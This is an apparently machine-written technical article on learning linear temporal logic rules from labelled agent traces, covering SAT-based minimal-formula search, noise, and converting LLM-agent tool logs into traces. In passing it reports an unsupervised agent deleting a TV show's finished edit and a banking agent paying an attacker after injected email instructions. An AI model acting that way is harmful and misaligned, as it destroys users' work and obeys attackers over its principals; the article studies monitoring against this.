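# Learning temporal-logic rules for agent behaviour from labelled traces: SAT-based inference and what the examples leave undetermined

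## Temporal-logic rules, repeating traces and the learning task

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about the order of events in time, such as "the agent deletes nothing before it has made a backup". Engineers use it to specify what a program, a robot or a software agent must and must not do, and verification tools can then check a system against the formula. To learn LTL from examples, a program takes recordings of behaviour, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and searches for a formula that agrees with every label. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018) showed how to do this search with a SAT solver, a program that looks for variable values that make a formula of ordinary true-or-false logic true. The method returns a formula of the smallest possible size, and several later methods extend it.

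### Why learn a rule from labels

People usually write LTL formulas by hand, and they often make mistakes. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers to translate English sentences into LTL. In one round, 57 students who had just had four lectures on LTL got 47% of the answers wrong. A group of 29 researchers with some earlier exposure to LTL got 28% wrong. When translating formulas into English, the students got 23% wrong and the researchers 15%. In *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, Neider and Roy (2025) count the shortage of usable specifications among the main bottlenecks of formal verification.

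Judging a run takes less expertise than writing a formula. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, imagine the user of a delivery robot who wants every pickup followed later by a delivery, with no other pickup in between. Few users could write the formula for this, G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)), yet the same users can see that a run in which the robot picks up twice and delivers once is wrong. This is plausible, but Roy and Huang assume it without testing it, since a program labels the runs in their experiments. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) lists other alternatives to writing formulas, including structured English, graphical interfaces and machine translation from natural language, alongside learning from good and bad behaviour.

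Learning a formula, rather than training an ordinary classifier on the labels, gives the rule an exact meaning. A tool can then decide whether two formulas are equivalent, or whether every behaviour of a modelled system satisfies one. A monitor, a program that watches a system as it runs, can raise an alarm when the system breaks the rule. *MENTOR* (2026) applies this to agents built on large language models. LTL formulas fix the permitted order of the agent's tool calls, and the system blocks a call that would violate that order.

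People can also read a formula, though this advantage is less certain than researchers tend to assume. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether specifications guaranteed that a team of robots would win a game of capture the flag. Participants chose from three answers and were right 45% of the time. They did well on specifications that guaranteed a win but were wrong more often than right on those that allowed the team to lose, so a person who inspects a faulty learned rule may well approve it. The specifications were in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with numerical thresholds and time limits. They were 17 to 49 symbols long, far longer than the rule discussed below.

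### Steps, traces and operators

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false at each time step. For an agent that can make backups and delete things, b means that it makes a backup in this step, and d means that it deletes something. Each step is written as the set of propositions that are true in it. The agent takes at most one action per step, so this set is {b}, {d} or, if it does neither, the empty set ∅. A trace is the sequence of these sets over a whole run.

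LTL was developed for systems that keep running, such as controllers and operating systems, so its traces are infinite. The trace {b}{d}∅^ω describes an agent that backs up, deletes, and then does nothing forever, where ω means infinite repetition. A lasso trace is any trace of the form uv^ω, where u is a finite, possibly empty beginning and v is a non-empty finite block that repeats forever. The trace above is a lasso, and so is ({b}{d})^ω, in which the agent alternately backs up and deletes forever.

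LTL formulas combine propositions with the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and with operators that refer to other steps. A formula is true or false at each step of a trace, and the trace satisfies the formula if the formula is true at the first step.

| Operator | True at a step if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X φ, "next" | φ is true at the following step | X d: the agent deletes in the second step |
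| φ U ψ, "until" | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every step from now until just before then | ¬d U b: the agent backs up at some point and deletes nothing before then |
| F φ, "eventually" | φ is true now or at some later step | F b: the agent backs up at least once |
| G φ, "always" | φ is true now and at every later step | G ¬d: the agent never deletes |
| φ R ψ, "release" | ψ is true up to and including the first step at which φ is true, or for ever if φ never is | b R ¬d: the agent deletes nothing unless it has already backed up |

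Only the temporal operators X and U are basic. F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ. Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues define φ R ψ as ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ) in *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017).

Recorded runs of agents are finite, and LTLf interprets the same formulas over finite traces. X φ then requires that a next step exist, and φ U ψ requires that ψ become true before the trace ends. This can change whether a formula is true. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) illustrates this with a formula of the shape G X b, which is true on {b}^ω but false on every finite trace because the last step has no successor.

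### The backup rule

Suppose the person who labels the agent's traces judges them by one specification, the intended rule, which forbids any deletion before a backup. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the kind of accident this rule guards against, in which an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season.

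In LTL the rule is ¬(¬b U d). The inner part, ¬b U d, is true when the agent deletes at some step without having backed up at any earlier step. The outer ¬ forbids this. The rule is equivalent to b R ¬d by the definition of R.

If we number the steps from 0, ¬b U d is true at step 0 exactly when some step contains a deletion and no earlier step contains a backup. In {b}{d}∅^ω, the only deletion is at step 1, and step 0 contains a backup. So ¬b U d is false, its negation is true, and the trace is acceptable. In ∅{d}∅^ω, the only deletion is also at step 1, but step 0 contains no backup. So ¬b U d is true and the agent has broken the rule.

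Under the rule b R ¬d, a single backup permits every later deletion, so {b}{d}^ω, one backup followed by endless deleting, is acceptable. An agent that never does anything also obeys the rule, because ∅^ω contains no deletion. The similar-looking ¬d U b is false on ∅^ω, because U requires the backup to happen eventually. In the round that Greenman and colleagues ran, about half of the 57 students overlooked this requirement when they put formulas into English.

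### Why lasso traces are enough

A program cannot store an arbitrary endless trace, but it can store a lasso trace as the pair (u, v). The pair for {b}{d}∅^ω is ({b}{d}, ∅). *Omega-Regular Robustness* (2025) points out that one trace has many such pairs. For example, ({b}{d}∅, ∅∅) describes the same trace.

Evaluating a formula on a lasso trace also takes finitely many steps. The truth of a formula at a step depends only on the trace from that step onwards, and *Constructing Concise Characteristic Samples for Acceptors of Omega Regular Languages* (2022) states that a lasso trace has at most |u| + |v| different continuations, where |u| and |v| are the lengths of its two parts. The trace {b}{d}∅^ω has three: the whole trace, the trace from the deletion onwards, and endless idling. A formula therefore has the same truth value at step 2 and at every later step.

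The other endless traces can be left out because two LTL formulas are equivalent exactly when they agree on all lasso traces. Farzan, Chen and colleagues, in *Extending Automated Compositional Verification to the Full Class of Omega-Regular Languages*, cite a theorem of Büchi that two ω-regular languages are equal exactly when they contain the same lasso traces. An ω-regular language is a set of endless traces that a finite automaton can recognise, and the traces that satisfy an LTL formula always form such a set.

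Suppose two formulas disagree on some endless trace. The traces on which they disagree form an ω-regular language, so some Büchi automaton accepts exactly those traces. A Büchi automaton accepts an endless trace if it can read it while passing through accepting states infinitely often. Because it has finitely many states, it must return to one of the accepting ones. Keeping the trace up to the first visit to that state, then repeating the stretch between the first two visits forever, gives a lasso trace that the automaton also accepts. The two formulas therefore disagree on this lasso trace.

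### Safety and liveness

A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite prefix that guarantees the violation, whatever follows. Such a prefix is called a bad prefix. The backup rule is a safety property, and ∅{d} is one of its bad prefixes, because the deletion comes before any backup and a later backup cannot repair the violation.

No finite beginning of a trace can violate a liveness property, because some continuation still satisfies it. For example, F b means "the agent backs up at some point", and an agent that has idled for a million steps can still back up in the next one.

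Many formulas express neither a safety property nor a liveness property. For example, ¬d U b is not a liveness property because it has the bad prefix {d}, and it is not a safety property because ∅^ω violates it without having a bad prefix. For an agent that takes one action at a time, ¬d U b is equivalent to the conjunction of the safety property b R ¬d and the liveness property F b. Alpern and Schneider (1985) proved in *Defining Liveness* that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

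The distinction determines which verdicts a monitor can reach on a learned formula. In Bollig (2026, *Runtime Verification*), a monitor outputs "true", "false" or "undecided" after each step, and outputs "true" or "false" only when no continuation could change the verdict. For the backup rule, the verdict is permanently "false" if the agent's first action is a deletion, and permanently "true" if it is a backup, because the rule then forbids nothing further. A monitor for F b can output "true" after a backup but never "false", so it never raises an alarm, however long the agent delays the backup.

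Deciding whether an arbitrary LTL formula expresses a safety property is computationally hard (PSPACE-complete). Zhu and colleagues use a simpler sufficient test: a formula expresses a safety property if it contains no U and applies ¬ only to propositions. This also rules out F, which is an abbreviation that uses U. For example, b R ¬d meets this condition, but the equivalent ¬(¬b U d) has to be rewritten first.

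### The learning task

The labelled traces form a sample, which consists of a finite set P of positive (acceptable) traces and a finite set N of negative (unacceptable) ones, with no trace in both. A formula is consistent with the sample if it is true on every trace in P and false on every trace in N.

The size of a formula is the number of its distinct subformulas. ¬(¬b U d) has size five: b, d, ¬b, ¬b U d and the whole formula. The equivalent b R ¬d has size four: b, d, ¬d and the whole formula. The size needed to express a property therefore depends on which operators the learner may use, and Neider and Gavran do not list R among theirs. Studies also count size differently. Neider and Roy's example (p U G q) ∨ X(G q) has six distinct subformulas, because G q and q each occur twice but count once. Roy and Huang would count eight, because they count every node of the formula's syntax tree,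 including repetitions.

Neider and Gavran define the task as computing a formula of minimal size that is consistent with a given sample. They call this passive learning because the learner works only from that sample. An active learner may ask for labels on further traces.

Without the demand for minimal size, the task would be trivial. Any positive trace differs from any negative trace at some first step, and a formula with enough X's can state what the positive trace has at that step. Joining these statements with "and" over all the negative traces gives one formula for each positive trace, and joining those formulas with "or" gives a formula consistent with the whole sample. The result is little more than a list of the sample, and Neider and Gavran reject it as overfitting. They also want small formulas because they believe people understand them more easily. There is little evidence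 for this. In the capture-the-flag experiment, neither the length nor the nesting of a specification had a significant effect on accuracy, though none of the specifications was as short as the formulas at issue here.

Both reasons concern overfitting and readability, and neither shows that the smallest formula is the one the labeller had in mind. The task is defined only in terms of P, N and size, not the intended rule. A learner succeeds once it finds a consistent formula and no smaller formula is consistent, even if other formulas of the same size fit the labels and mean something else. Suppose {b}{d}∅^ω is the only positive trace and ∅{d}∅^ω the only negative one. The proposition b, "the agent backs up in the first step", fits both labels and has size one, so it is the correct answer to the task. But b is false on a trace where the agent waits one step, backs up and then deletes, which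 the backup rule allows.

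## Turning agent rollouts into labelled traces

A learner needs labelled traces, but each agent run is recorded as a rollout, a finite log of its tool calls, arguments and results. To turn a rollout into a trace, someone has to choose which facts about each step to keep and decide what follows the last step. Both choices affect which formulas fit the labels, and a poor choice can mean that no formula fits.

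### Choosing the propositions

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, record each step of a language-model agent as the name of the tool it called, the arguments, the result and the position in the run. A proposition is a yes-or-no test on that record, such as whether the agent called the search tool with a certain query. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example in which one proposition means that the agent has authenticated itself and another that it accesses data. For the backup rule, b can mean that the step calls the backup tool, and d that it calls the deletion tool. If an agent reads a folder, backs it up and deletes it, the trace begins ∅{b}{d}.

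Whoever sets up the mapping also decides what counts as a step. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) converted recorded runs into events that a monitor could check. One run had four calls: search_db, read, confirm_for_deletion and delete. They kept the last two, as an approval and a destructive action, and dropped the first two, which only read data. Dropping such steps doesn't affect the backup rule, which has the same truth value on ∅∅{b}{d} as on {b}{d}. But the formula b, "the agent backs up in the first step", is true only on the shorter trace, so dropping steps can change what the learner returns.

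The mapping can also contain mistakes. Kekatos and colleagues classified tools by keywords in their names. The keyword "ack", meant to catch approvals, also matched unrelated Slack tools, and some read-only tools were classed as approvals or payments. After they corrected these errors, the share of successful attacks that their rules flagged rose from 61.6% to 70.1%, and the share of harmless runs flagged fell from 31.7% to 29.3%. In a separate check on 54 hand-classified tool names, the keywords gave exactly the right classes for 47. *MENTOR* uses a language model as a labeler, because the task and some tool outputs are in natural language. A language model can handle more kinds of log, but it can misread them.

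Even a correct mapping can discard the fact that the label depends on. Suppose that in one rollout the agent calls the backup tool, the tool reports success, and the agent deletes the folder. In another, the tool reports that the disk is full, and the agent deletes the folder anyway. The labeller accepts the first and rejects the second, but both become {b}{d}. A formula has only one truth value on a trace, so no formula is consistent with both labels. Neider and Gavran guarantee a consistent formula only when no trace is both positive and negative. Otherwise their algorithm, which tries larger and larger formulas until one fits, would never stop. Such collisions are therefore worth checking for first, by comparing the traces themselves rather than the stored pairs (u, v), since many pairs can represent the same trace.

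Kekatos and colleagues describe a collision of this kind in recorded data. In two runs, a banking agent makes the same three calls: it reads the inbox, gets the past transactions and sends money. In one run it pays a supplier's invoice, and in the other it pays an attacker whose instructions were in an email. The runs differ only in the arguments and results of the calls.

Refining the propositions fixes this. If b means that a backup succeeded, the rollout with the full disk becomes ∅{d}, which breaks the rule. If it matters which folder the agent backed up, each folder needs its own b and d. Elkoussy and Perez don't write these out by hand. Their language has rules of the form "for every file", which a program instantiates with the files in the trace. But each added proposition doubles the number of possible steps, which is 2^k for k propositions, and an irrelevant one, such as the day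 of the week, may happen to separate the positive traces from the negative ones in a small sample and end up in the learned rule.

A mapping cannot recover an event that the log lacks. Kekatos and colleagues looked for explicit approvals in three public collections of agent runs and found them in none of 6,899 AgentDojo runs, 6 of 483 STAC runs and 2 of 571 R-Judge records. None of the collections had timestamps. In AgentDojo the user writes a single message and the agent then works alone, so nobody can approve anything. If logs lacked backups in the same way, b would be false at every step. Whenever the backup rule fitted the labels, the smaller formula G ¬d ("the agent never deletes") would fit them too.

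### Continuing after the last step

Suppose an agent waits for one step and deletes something in the next, and the log ends there. We write this rollout as ∅{d}. The table shows four ways to treat it and how each affects three formulas. G F d means that the agent deletes infinitely often, and F G d means that it deletes at every step from some point on.

| Treatment | Trace | G F d | F G d | b R ¬d |
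|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last step | ∅{d}^ω | true | true | false |
| Append an idle loop | ∅{d}∅^ω | false | false | false |
| Use a loop found in a simulator | (∅{d})^ω | true | false | false |
| Keep the trace finite and use LTLf | ∅{d} | true | true | false |

The backup rule is false in every row because all four traces begin with the bad prefix ∅{d}. The other two formulas depend on what happens after the log ends. Under LTLf they mean the same thing, because on a finite trace G F φ and F G φ are both true exactly when φ is true at the last step, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*.

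The reasonable way to extend a finished trace depends on its propositions. In *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali consider repeating the last step suitable for propositions that describe the state of the world. For propositions that stand for actions, they find it more natural to repeat an "end" event forever, with everything else false. For example, a door that is open when the recording stops usually stays open, but an agent that has deleted a file does not go on deleting. In *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights*, Zhu and De Giacomo (2022) represent stopping as an idle loop in which no action proposition is true, so a finished run looks like an agent that is only waiting. An explicit event helps where that difference matters, and *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) has one for runs in which tool calling ends in an error.

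The choice between LTLf and the "end" loop makes no difference for many rules. De Giacomo and colleagues call a formula insensitive to infiniteness if it is true on a finite trace exactly when it is true on that trace followed by "end" forever, and they give a test for this that a program can run. All but one of the patterns in Declare, a language for describing business processes, are insensitive. The insensitive patterns include "b only if a has happened before", which is the backup rule for an agent that takes one action at a time. The simple formula G a is not insensitive, because it is true on the one-step trace {a} but false once the trace continues with "end".

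The search also covers formulas outside this class, and for these formulas an idle loop removes information. If every trace in the sample ends in ∅^ω, then G F d is false and F G ¬d is true on all of them, whatever the agent did. We then cannot tell from the labels whether the labeller cares about the agent's long-run behaviour.

A finite-state simulator can supply the real continuation. If the agent and its environment are deterministic, the run must eventually return to an earlier state, and it repeats from there. The state has to include the agent's memory, so a language-model agent whose context grows with every call never returns to an earlier state. If there is any randomness, the loop is only one of several possible futures.

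LTLf makes no assumption about the future, and recent work such as *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025) uses it. But whether an LTLf formula holds can depend on where the recording stops. The formula X X true holds on every infinite trace, whereas in LTLf it holds only if the trace has at least three steps. If the bad runs in a sample happen to be longer than the good ones, or a step limit cut some of them short, the learner can separate good runs from bad by length alone.

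Finite-trace formulas can also describe endless behaviour. The logic in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) can require an LTLf formula to be true on every finite prefix of an endless trace, on some prefix, on infinitely many prefixes, or on all but finitely many. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) translates LTL, including F G formulas, into this logic. A learner that used these formulas would still need a way to continue each rollout, because the formulas describe endless traces.

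### What a label establishes

Under a safety rule, "unacceptable" is a stronger verdict than "acceptable" because it applies to every continuation of the rollout. Since ∅{d} is a bad prefix of the backup rule, judging it once justifies a negative label on ∅{d}∅^ω, ∅{d}{b}^ω and every other continuation. The rollout ∅∅ is acceptable so far, but the agent may delete in the next step. A positive label on ∅∅∅^ω is correct for that trace but does not determine the label for ∅∅{d}∅^ω.

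For F b, by contrast, only a positive verdict on an unfinished run is final. Elkoussy and Perez account for this when checking rules during a run. Their program can block a call that definitely violates a rule, but it evaluates rules that require something to happen eventually only after the run is over.

Conversion can also make a correct label wrong. If the rule allows the agent to delete at most once, a labeller would accept the rollout {b}{d}. Repeating the last step gives {b}{d}^ω, which breaks the rule by deleting infinitely often but keeps the positive label. Adding an idle loop instead would avoid this. It is safest to have the labeller judge the converted trace.

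A label on a whole trace also leaves open which step was wrong. In {d}{b}{d}∅^ω, labelled "unacceptable", the first deletion violates the backup rule, the second violates G(b → G ¬d), "no deletion after a backup", and each violates G ¬d. The label is consistent with all three formulas. If the labeller adds that no continuation after the first step would have been acceptable, then {d}∅^ω is negative as well, which excludes G(b → G ¬d) but not G ¬d.

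Some labels record the outcome of a run but not how the agent reached it. In an example from Elkoussy and Perez, two runs give the same correct answer to a question about some code, but the agent searched the code and read the file in only one of them. A labeller who sees only the answers accepts both. Similarly, AgentDojo's labels record whether the attacker's task and the user's task succeeded. A formula that fits such labels predicts success, which may have little to do with the procedure the agent should follow. An agent that deletes a file without a backup would count as well behaved if it never needed the file later.

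### Wrong labels

People mislabel runs, and a learner that must fit every label has to fit the mistakes too. If someone accidentally accepts ∅{d}∅^ω, the backup rule is no longer consistent with the sample, and the learner has to look for some other formula, often a larger one. Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data*, therefore allow a limited share of errors. They define the loss of a formula as

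loss = (number of traces the formula misclassifies) / (number of traces in the sample)

and search for a smallest formula whose loss is at most a chosen threshold κ. With 20 traces and κ = 0.05, the formula may get one trace wrong.

They find it with a MaxSAT solver. Like an ordinary SAT solver, it must satisfy a set of hard clauses, but it also accepts weighted soft clauses and maximises the total weight of those it satisfies. The hard clauses ensure that the variables describe a valid formula of size n and that its truth values on each trace follow the definitions of the operators. Each trace adds one soft clause, which is satisfied when the formula agrees with the trace's label. This clause normally has weight 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of traces, so the satisfied weight is 1 minus the loss. The program starts with n = 1 and increases n until this weight reaches 1 − κ.

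Gaglione and colleagues tested this on 148 samples of 12 to 1,000 traces, generated from common LTL patterns, with a limit of 900 seconds per run. When they flipped up to 5% of the labels, timeouts rose from 36 to 124 for the exact SAT method and from 26 to 40 for MaxSAT with κ = 0.1. MaxSAT with κ = 0.05 still timed out 87 times, so the threshold has to be large for the method to be fast.

The gain in speed comes largely from accepting smaller formulas, which may not be the right ones. On the noisy samples, the formulas found with κ = 0.1 had an average size of 2.54, but nine of the twelve patterns behind the samples have size five or more, so the tolerance probably removed parts of the real rule. The experiments measured running time and formula size, not whether the method recovered the pattern.

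A tolerance is especially risky for safety rules, because violations are often rare. Suppose a sample has 99 acceptable traces and one in which the agent deletes before a backup. The formula "true" accepts every trace, so it misclassifies only the violation and has a loss of 0.01. With κ = 0.05, the learner can return "true" and treat the violation as a labelling error. Gaglione and colleagues describe the reverse case, with one positive trace, 99 negative ones and the formula "false". In a second algorithm, which combines several small formulas into a decision tree, they give half of the total weight to the positive traces and half to the negative ones. With these weights, "true" would have a loss of 0.5 in the first example.

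Five of the twelve entries in Neider and Roy's comparison of learners tolerate noise, but only one of these, the MaxSAT method, guarantees a smallest formula. It assumes that no trace has both labels, so it is not meant for the collisions described earlier.

### Wrong traces

A correctly labelled trace can still contain errors, for example because a sensor failed or the program that sets the propositions misread a tool's output. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, assume that at most k entries of a recorded trace are wrong, where an entry is the truth value of one proposition at one step. For each recorded trace, they form an uncertainty group containing every trace of the same length that differs from it in at most k entries. For {b}{d} and k = 1, the group is {b}{d}, ∅{d}, {b,d}{d}, {b}∅ and {b}{b,d}. The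 group grows quickly with trace length and k, reaching 10,701 traces for two propositions, 20 steps and k = 3.

The learned formula should agree with the label on at least one trace from each group. Each candidate trace tr has a variable z_tr that is 1 if the solver selects it and 0 otherwise, and hard constraints require the formula to classify the selected traces correctly. If the solver selects no trace from a group, it incurs a penalty of 1/|T|, where |T| is the number of recorded traces. The penalty for a group can be written as (1/|T|) · ∏(1 − z_tr), where the product is over the traces in the group and is 1 only if every z_tr is 0. Minimising the sum of these penalties is a pseudo-Boolean optimisation problem, which has a numerical objective over variables that are 0 or 1.

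This gives the learner a great deal of freedom. If good and bad behaviour differ in only one entry, allowing one wrong entry can erase the difference. Suppose {b}{d} is positive, ∅{d} is negative and k = 1. Each trace is then in the other's group. The problem definition lets the learner assume that the first recording should have been ∅{d} and the second {b}{d}, so even ¬b, "the agent does not back up in the first step", fits both labels.

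Fahim and colleagues compared their method with the MaxSAT learner and with a version of that learner modified to let the user require certain propositions in the formula, as their own method does. Their method recovered the true formula in none of the ten test cases and was slower than both alternatives in nine. Four cases concerned an air conditioner with the rule G((hot ∧ Occ) → X AC), which means that whenever the room is hot and occupied, the cooling is on in the next step. In three of these, the method returned G(AC → Occ), which means that the cooling runs only when the room is occupied. An air conditioner that never turns on satisfies this formula, even when the room is hot and occupied.

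The other six cases used common patterns over two propositions, x0 and x1. Two of the six learned formulas, x0 and ¬x0, contain no temporal operator, so the method recovered part of the temporal structure in at most four cases, not the five that Fahim and colleagues report. The modified MaxSAT learner returned the same formula as their method in three cases. Their method did better on G(x1 → G x0), where it found G(x1 → x0) and kept the outer "always" that the modified learner lost.

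The losses would matter for an agent. Suppose x0 is a deletion and x1 a backup. When the true formula was F x1 → (¬x0 U x1), the method learned ¬x0 U x1, which rejects an agent that does nothing, although the true formula accepts it. When the true formula was G ¬x0, "never delete", the method learned ¬x0, "do not delete in the first step". A monitor that enforced this learned formula would permit every deletion from the second step onwards.

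## How the SAT search finds a smallest consistent formula

Neider and Gavran's program looks for a formula consistent with the sample, first of size 1, then of size 2, and so on. For each size n, it builds a formula Φₙ of propositional logic, which has true-or-false variables but no temporal operators. A SAT solver then looks for an assignment of values to these variables that makes Φₙ true. Such an assignment exists exactly when some LTL formula of size n fits all the labels. If none exists, the program moves on to n + 1. Otherwise it reads the LTL formula off the assignment and stops.

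The method borrows from bounded model checking, in which a SAT solver searches for a run of limited length that violates a given formula. Here the solver is given the traces and searches for an LTL formula, so Φₙ needs some variables that describe the formula and others that hold its truth values on the traces.

### Variables for the unknown formula

A syntax graph has one node for each distinct subformula, with links from each node to its operands. Repeated subformulas share a node, so the number of nodes is the size of the formula. A syntax tree duplicates the shared parts, and Neider and Roy point out that it can have exponentially more nodes.

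The program numbers the nodes from 1 to n so that every node has a higher number than its children. The root is node n, and node 1 must be a proposition because a child would need a lower number. For the backup rule ¬(¬b U d), one possible numbering is 1 for b, 2 for ¬b, 3 for d, 4 for ¬b U d and 5 for the whole formula.

The variable x(i, λ) is true if node i has the label λ, which is either a proposition or one of the operators ∧, ∨, ¬, →, F, G, U and X. The variable l(i, j) is true if node j is the left child of node i, and r(i, j) is true if node j is the right child. Under the numbering above, the variables that describe the backup rule are x(1, b), x(2, ¬), l(2, 1), x(3, d), x(4, U), l(4, 2), r(4, 3), x(5, ¬) and l(5, 4).

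Φₙ requires each node to have exactly one label. For each node i, one condition requires at least one of the variables x(i, λ) to be true, and a further condition for each pair of labels prevents both of their variables from being true. Similar conditions give each node from 2 to n exactly one left child and exactly one right child. Node 1 must have a proposition as its label. Operators such as ¬ have only one operand and propositions have none, so the program ignores the children they don't need.

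Later learners reuse this graph. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (2024) rules out cycles by requiring that no node has a path to itself, instead of relying on the numbering.

### Truth values along a trace

For a lasso trace uv^ω, let s = |u| be the position where the loop starts and m = |u| + |v| the number of positions before the first repetition. The variable y(i, t) is true if the subformula at node i is true at position t, for t from 0 to m − 1. Each trace has its own y variables, but all traces share the x, l and r variables because every trace is checked against the same formula.

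Later positions need no variables of their own. The trace from step s + k onwards is identical to the trace from step s + (k mod |v|) onwards, so every formula has the same truth value at both steps.

Each constraint on the truth values applies only if the solver has chosen the matching label and children. For negation, Φₙ contains

(x(i, ¬) ∧ l(i, j)) → (y(i, t) ↔ ¬y(j, t))

for every node i, every possible child j and every position t. If the solver gives node i some other label, the left side is false and the constraint has no effect. The other constraints have the same form, and the table lists the value that each one gives to y(i, t).

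| Label of node i | Value of y(i, t) |
|---|---|
| proposition p | true exactly when p is in the set at position t |
| ¬, with child j | ¬y(j, t) |
| ∨, with children j and k | y(j, t) ∨ y(k, t) |
| X, with child j | y(j, t + 1) if t < m − 1, and y(j, s) if t = m − 1 |
| U, with children j and k | true if y(k, t′) is true at some position t′ that the trace reaches from t, and y(j, t″) is true at every position t″ passed on the way |

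X needs a special case at the last position, because the next position is the start of the loop. In ({b}{d})^ω, for example, s = 0 and m = 2, so the last position is 1. The agent deletes there, and X b is true because b is true at position 0.

For U, the positions passed on the way depend on where t lies. If t is in the initial part u, then t′ can be any position from t to m − 1, and the trace passes t, …, t′ − 1 before reaching it. If t is in the loop, then t′ can be any loop position, including one before t, which the trace reaches on its next pass. The positions passed are then

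- {t, …, t′ − 1} if t ≤ t′,
- {t, …, m − 1} ∪ {s, …, t′ − 1} if t′ < t.

In (∅{b}∅)^ω, for instance, the next backup after position 2 is at position 1, and the trace passes through positions 2 and 0 before reaching it. Checking one full turn of the loop is enough, because if the right operand of U is true at some later step, it was already true at the same loop position one turn earlier, and the left operand must hold at fewer positions before that earlier step.

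As printed, Neider and Gavran's definition also uses the wrap-around case when t′ = t, which must be a slip. That case would require the left operand to be true around the whole loop even when the right operand is true immediately. The formula ¬d U d would then be false on {d}^ω, although the agent deletes in the first step. The set must be empty when t′ = t, as it is above.

The constraint for U lists the possible positions t′ for ψ, so φ U ψ can be true only if ψ is true at one of them. A shorter constraint based on the equivalence of φ U ψ and ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ U ψ)) wouldn't determine the truth values on a loop. If φ is true at every loop position and ψ at none, φ U ψ is false, but setting its value to true everywhere on the loop also satisfies the equivalence.

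The constraints for F and G follow the same pattern. At a position t in u, F φ is true if φ is true at some position from t to m − 1. Within the loop, F φ is true everywhere if φ is true at any loop position, and false everywhere otherwise.

The last constraints in Φₙ require y(n, 0), the value of the whole formula at the first step, to be true for each trace labelled positive and false for each trace labelled negative. The other constraints only define what a formula is and how to evaluate it.

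The published tool reads traces as plain text. According to Gavran's *samples2LTL*, the user lists the values of the propositions at each step and gives the position where the loop starts. If b is listed first and d second, {b}{d}∅^ω becomes 1,0;0,1;0,0::2. The user also chooses the operators and a maximum depth for the search.

### How large Φₙ becomes

Let |S|, the size of the sample, be the sum of |u| + |v| over all traces. With k propositions and eight operators, Φₙ has n(k + 8) variables for labels, n(n − 1) for children and n|S| for truth values. Neider and Gavran summarise this as O(n² + n|S|), which treats k as fixed. They add a term for the propositions in slides for a 2019 talk. This term can matter for agent logs, where every tool may need its own proposition.

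The length of Φₙ grows faster, at O(n² + n³ Σ|uv|³), where the sum is over all traces. Both cubes come from the constraint for U, which covers up to n³ choices of a node and its two children. For each choice and each trace, it covers every combination of a position t, a possible position t′, and a position passed on the way from t to t′. Doubling the length of every trace can therefore make Φₙ about eight times as long, while doubling the number of traces only about doubles its length.

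### Why the search stops at a smallest formula

The proof has to show that Φₙ does what it is meant to do, and that some Φₙ is satisfiable.

If a consistent formula of size n exists, then Φₙ is satisfiable. We can number the nodes of the formula's syntax graph from the propositions up, set x, l and r to match, and give each y(i, t) the truth value of subformula i at position t. This assignment satisfies every constraint, including those for the labels.

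In any satisfying assignment that the solver finds, the x, l and r variables describe a formula. As we go up from node 1, each y(i, t) must equal the actual truth value at node i, because the constraints determine it from children whose values are already correct. At the root, the formula is therefore true on the positive traces and false on the negative ones, so it is consistent.

Neider and Gavran state that this formula has size n, but their constraints guarantee only that its size is at most n, because they don't force the solver to use every node. With n = 2, for example, node 1 can have the label b and node 2, the root, the label d. The root then represents just d, which has size one. The first formula the program finds still has size exactly n and is a smallest consistent formula, because if a smaller one existed, the program would have found one in an earlier round.

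It remains to show that the loop ends. It does, because the overfitted formula that lists differences between traces is always consistent. In symbols, this formula is

⋁_{α ∈ P} ⋀_{β ∈ N} D(α, β)

where D(α, β) has one X for each step before the first at which α and β differ, followed by a complete description of that step in α: each proposition that is true there, and the negation of each one that is false. D(α, β) is therefore true on α and false on β.

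A bound on the first step at which two traces differ also bounds how large a consistent formula needs to be. Lutz, Neider and Roy (2022), in *Specification sketching for Linear Temporal Logic*, show that two different lasso traces u₁v₁^ω and u₂v₂^ω differ within the first max(|u₁|, |u₂|) + lcm(|v₁|, |v₂|) steps, where lcm is the least common multiple. After max(|u₁|, |u₂|) steps both traces are in their loops, and together they repeat every lcm(|v₁|, |v₂|) steps, so if they agree for one such period, they agree forever. Lutz and colleagues conclude that a consistent formula of size O(|S|⁴) always exists, because there are at most |S|² pairs of a positive and a negative trace, and each pair needs O(|S|²) X operators.

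The order of the connectives matters. Neider and Roy's survey has "and" over the positive traces and "or" over the negative ones, which in general doesn't give a consistent formula. In the example below, that order gives a formula that rejects both positive traces.

### A run on four traces

Suppose the labeller accepts {b}{d}∅^ω, in which the agent backs up and then deletes, and ∅^ω, in which it does nothing. The labeller rejects {d}∅^ω and ∅{d}∅^ω, in which the agent deletes without a backup, immediately or after one idle step. All four labels agree with the backup rule.

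The formula that lists differences gives an upper limit for the search. {b}{d}∅^ω differs from both negative traces in the first step, where it has a backup and no deletion. ∅^ω differs from {d}∅^ω in the first step and from ∅{d}∅^ω in the second. After removing a repetition, the formula is

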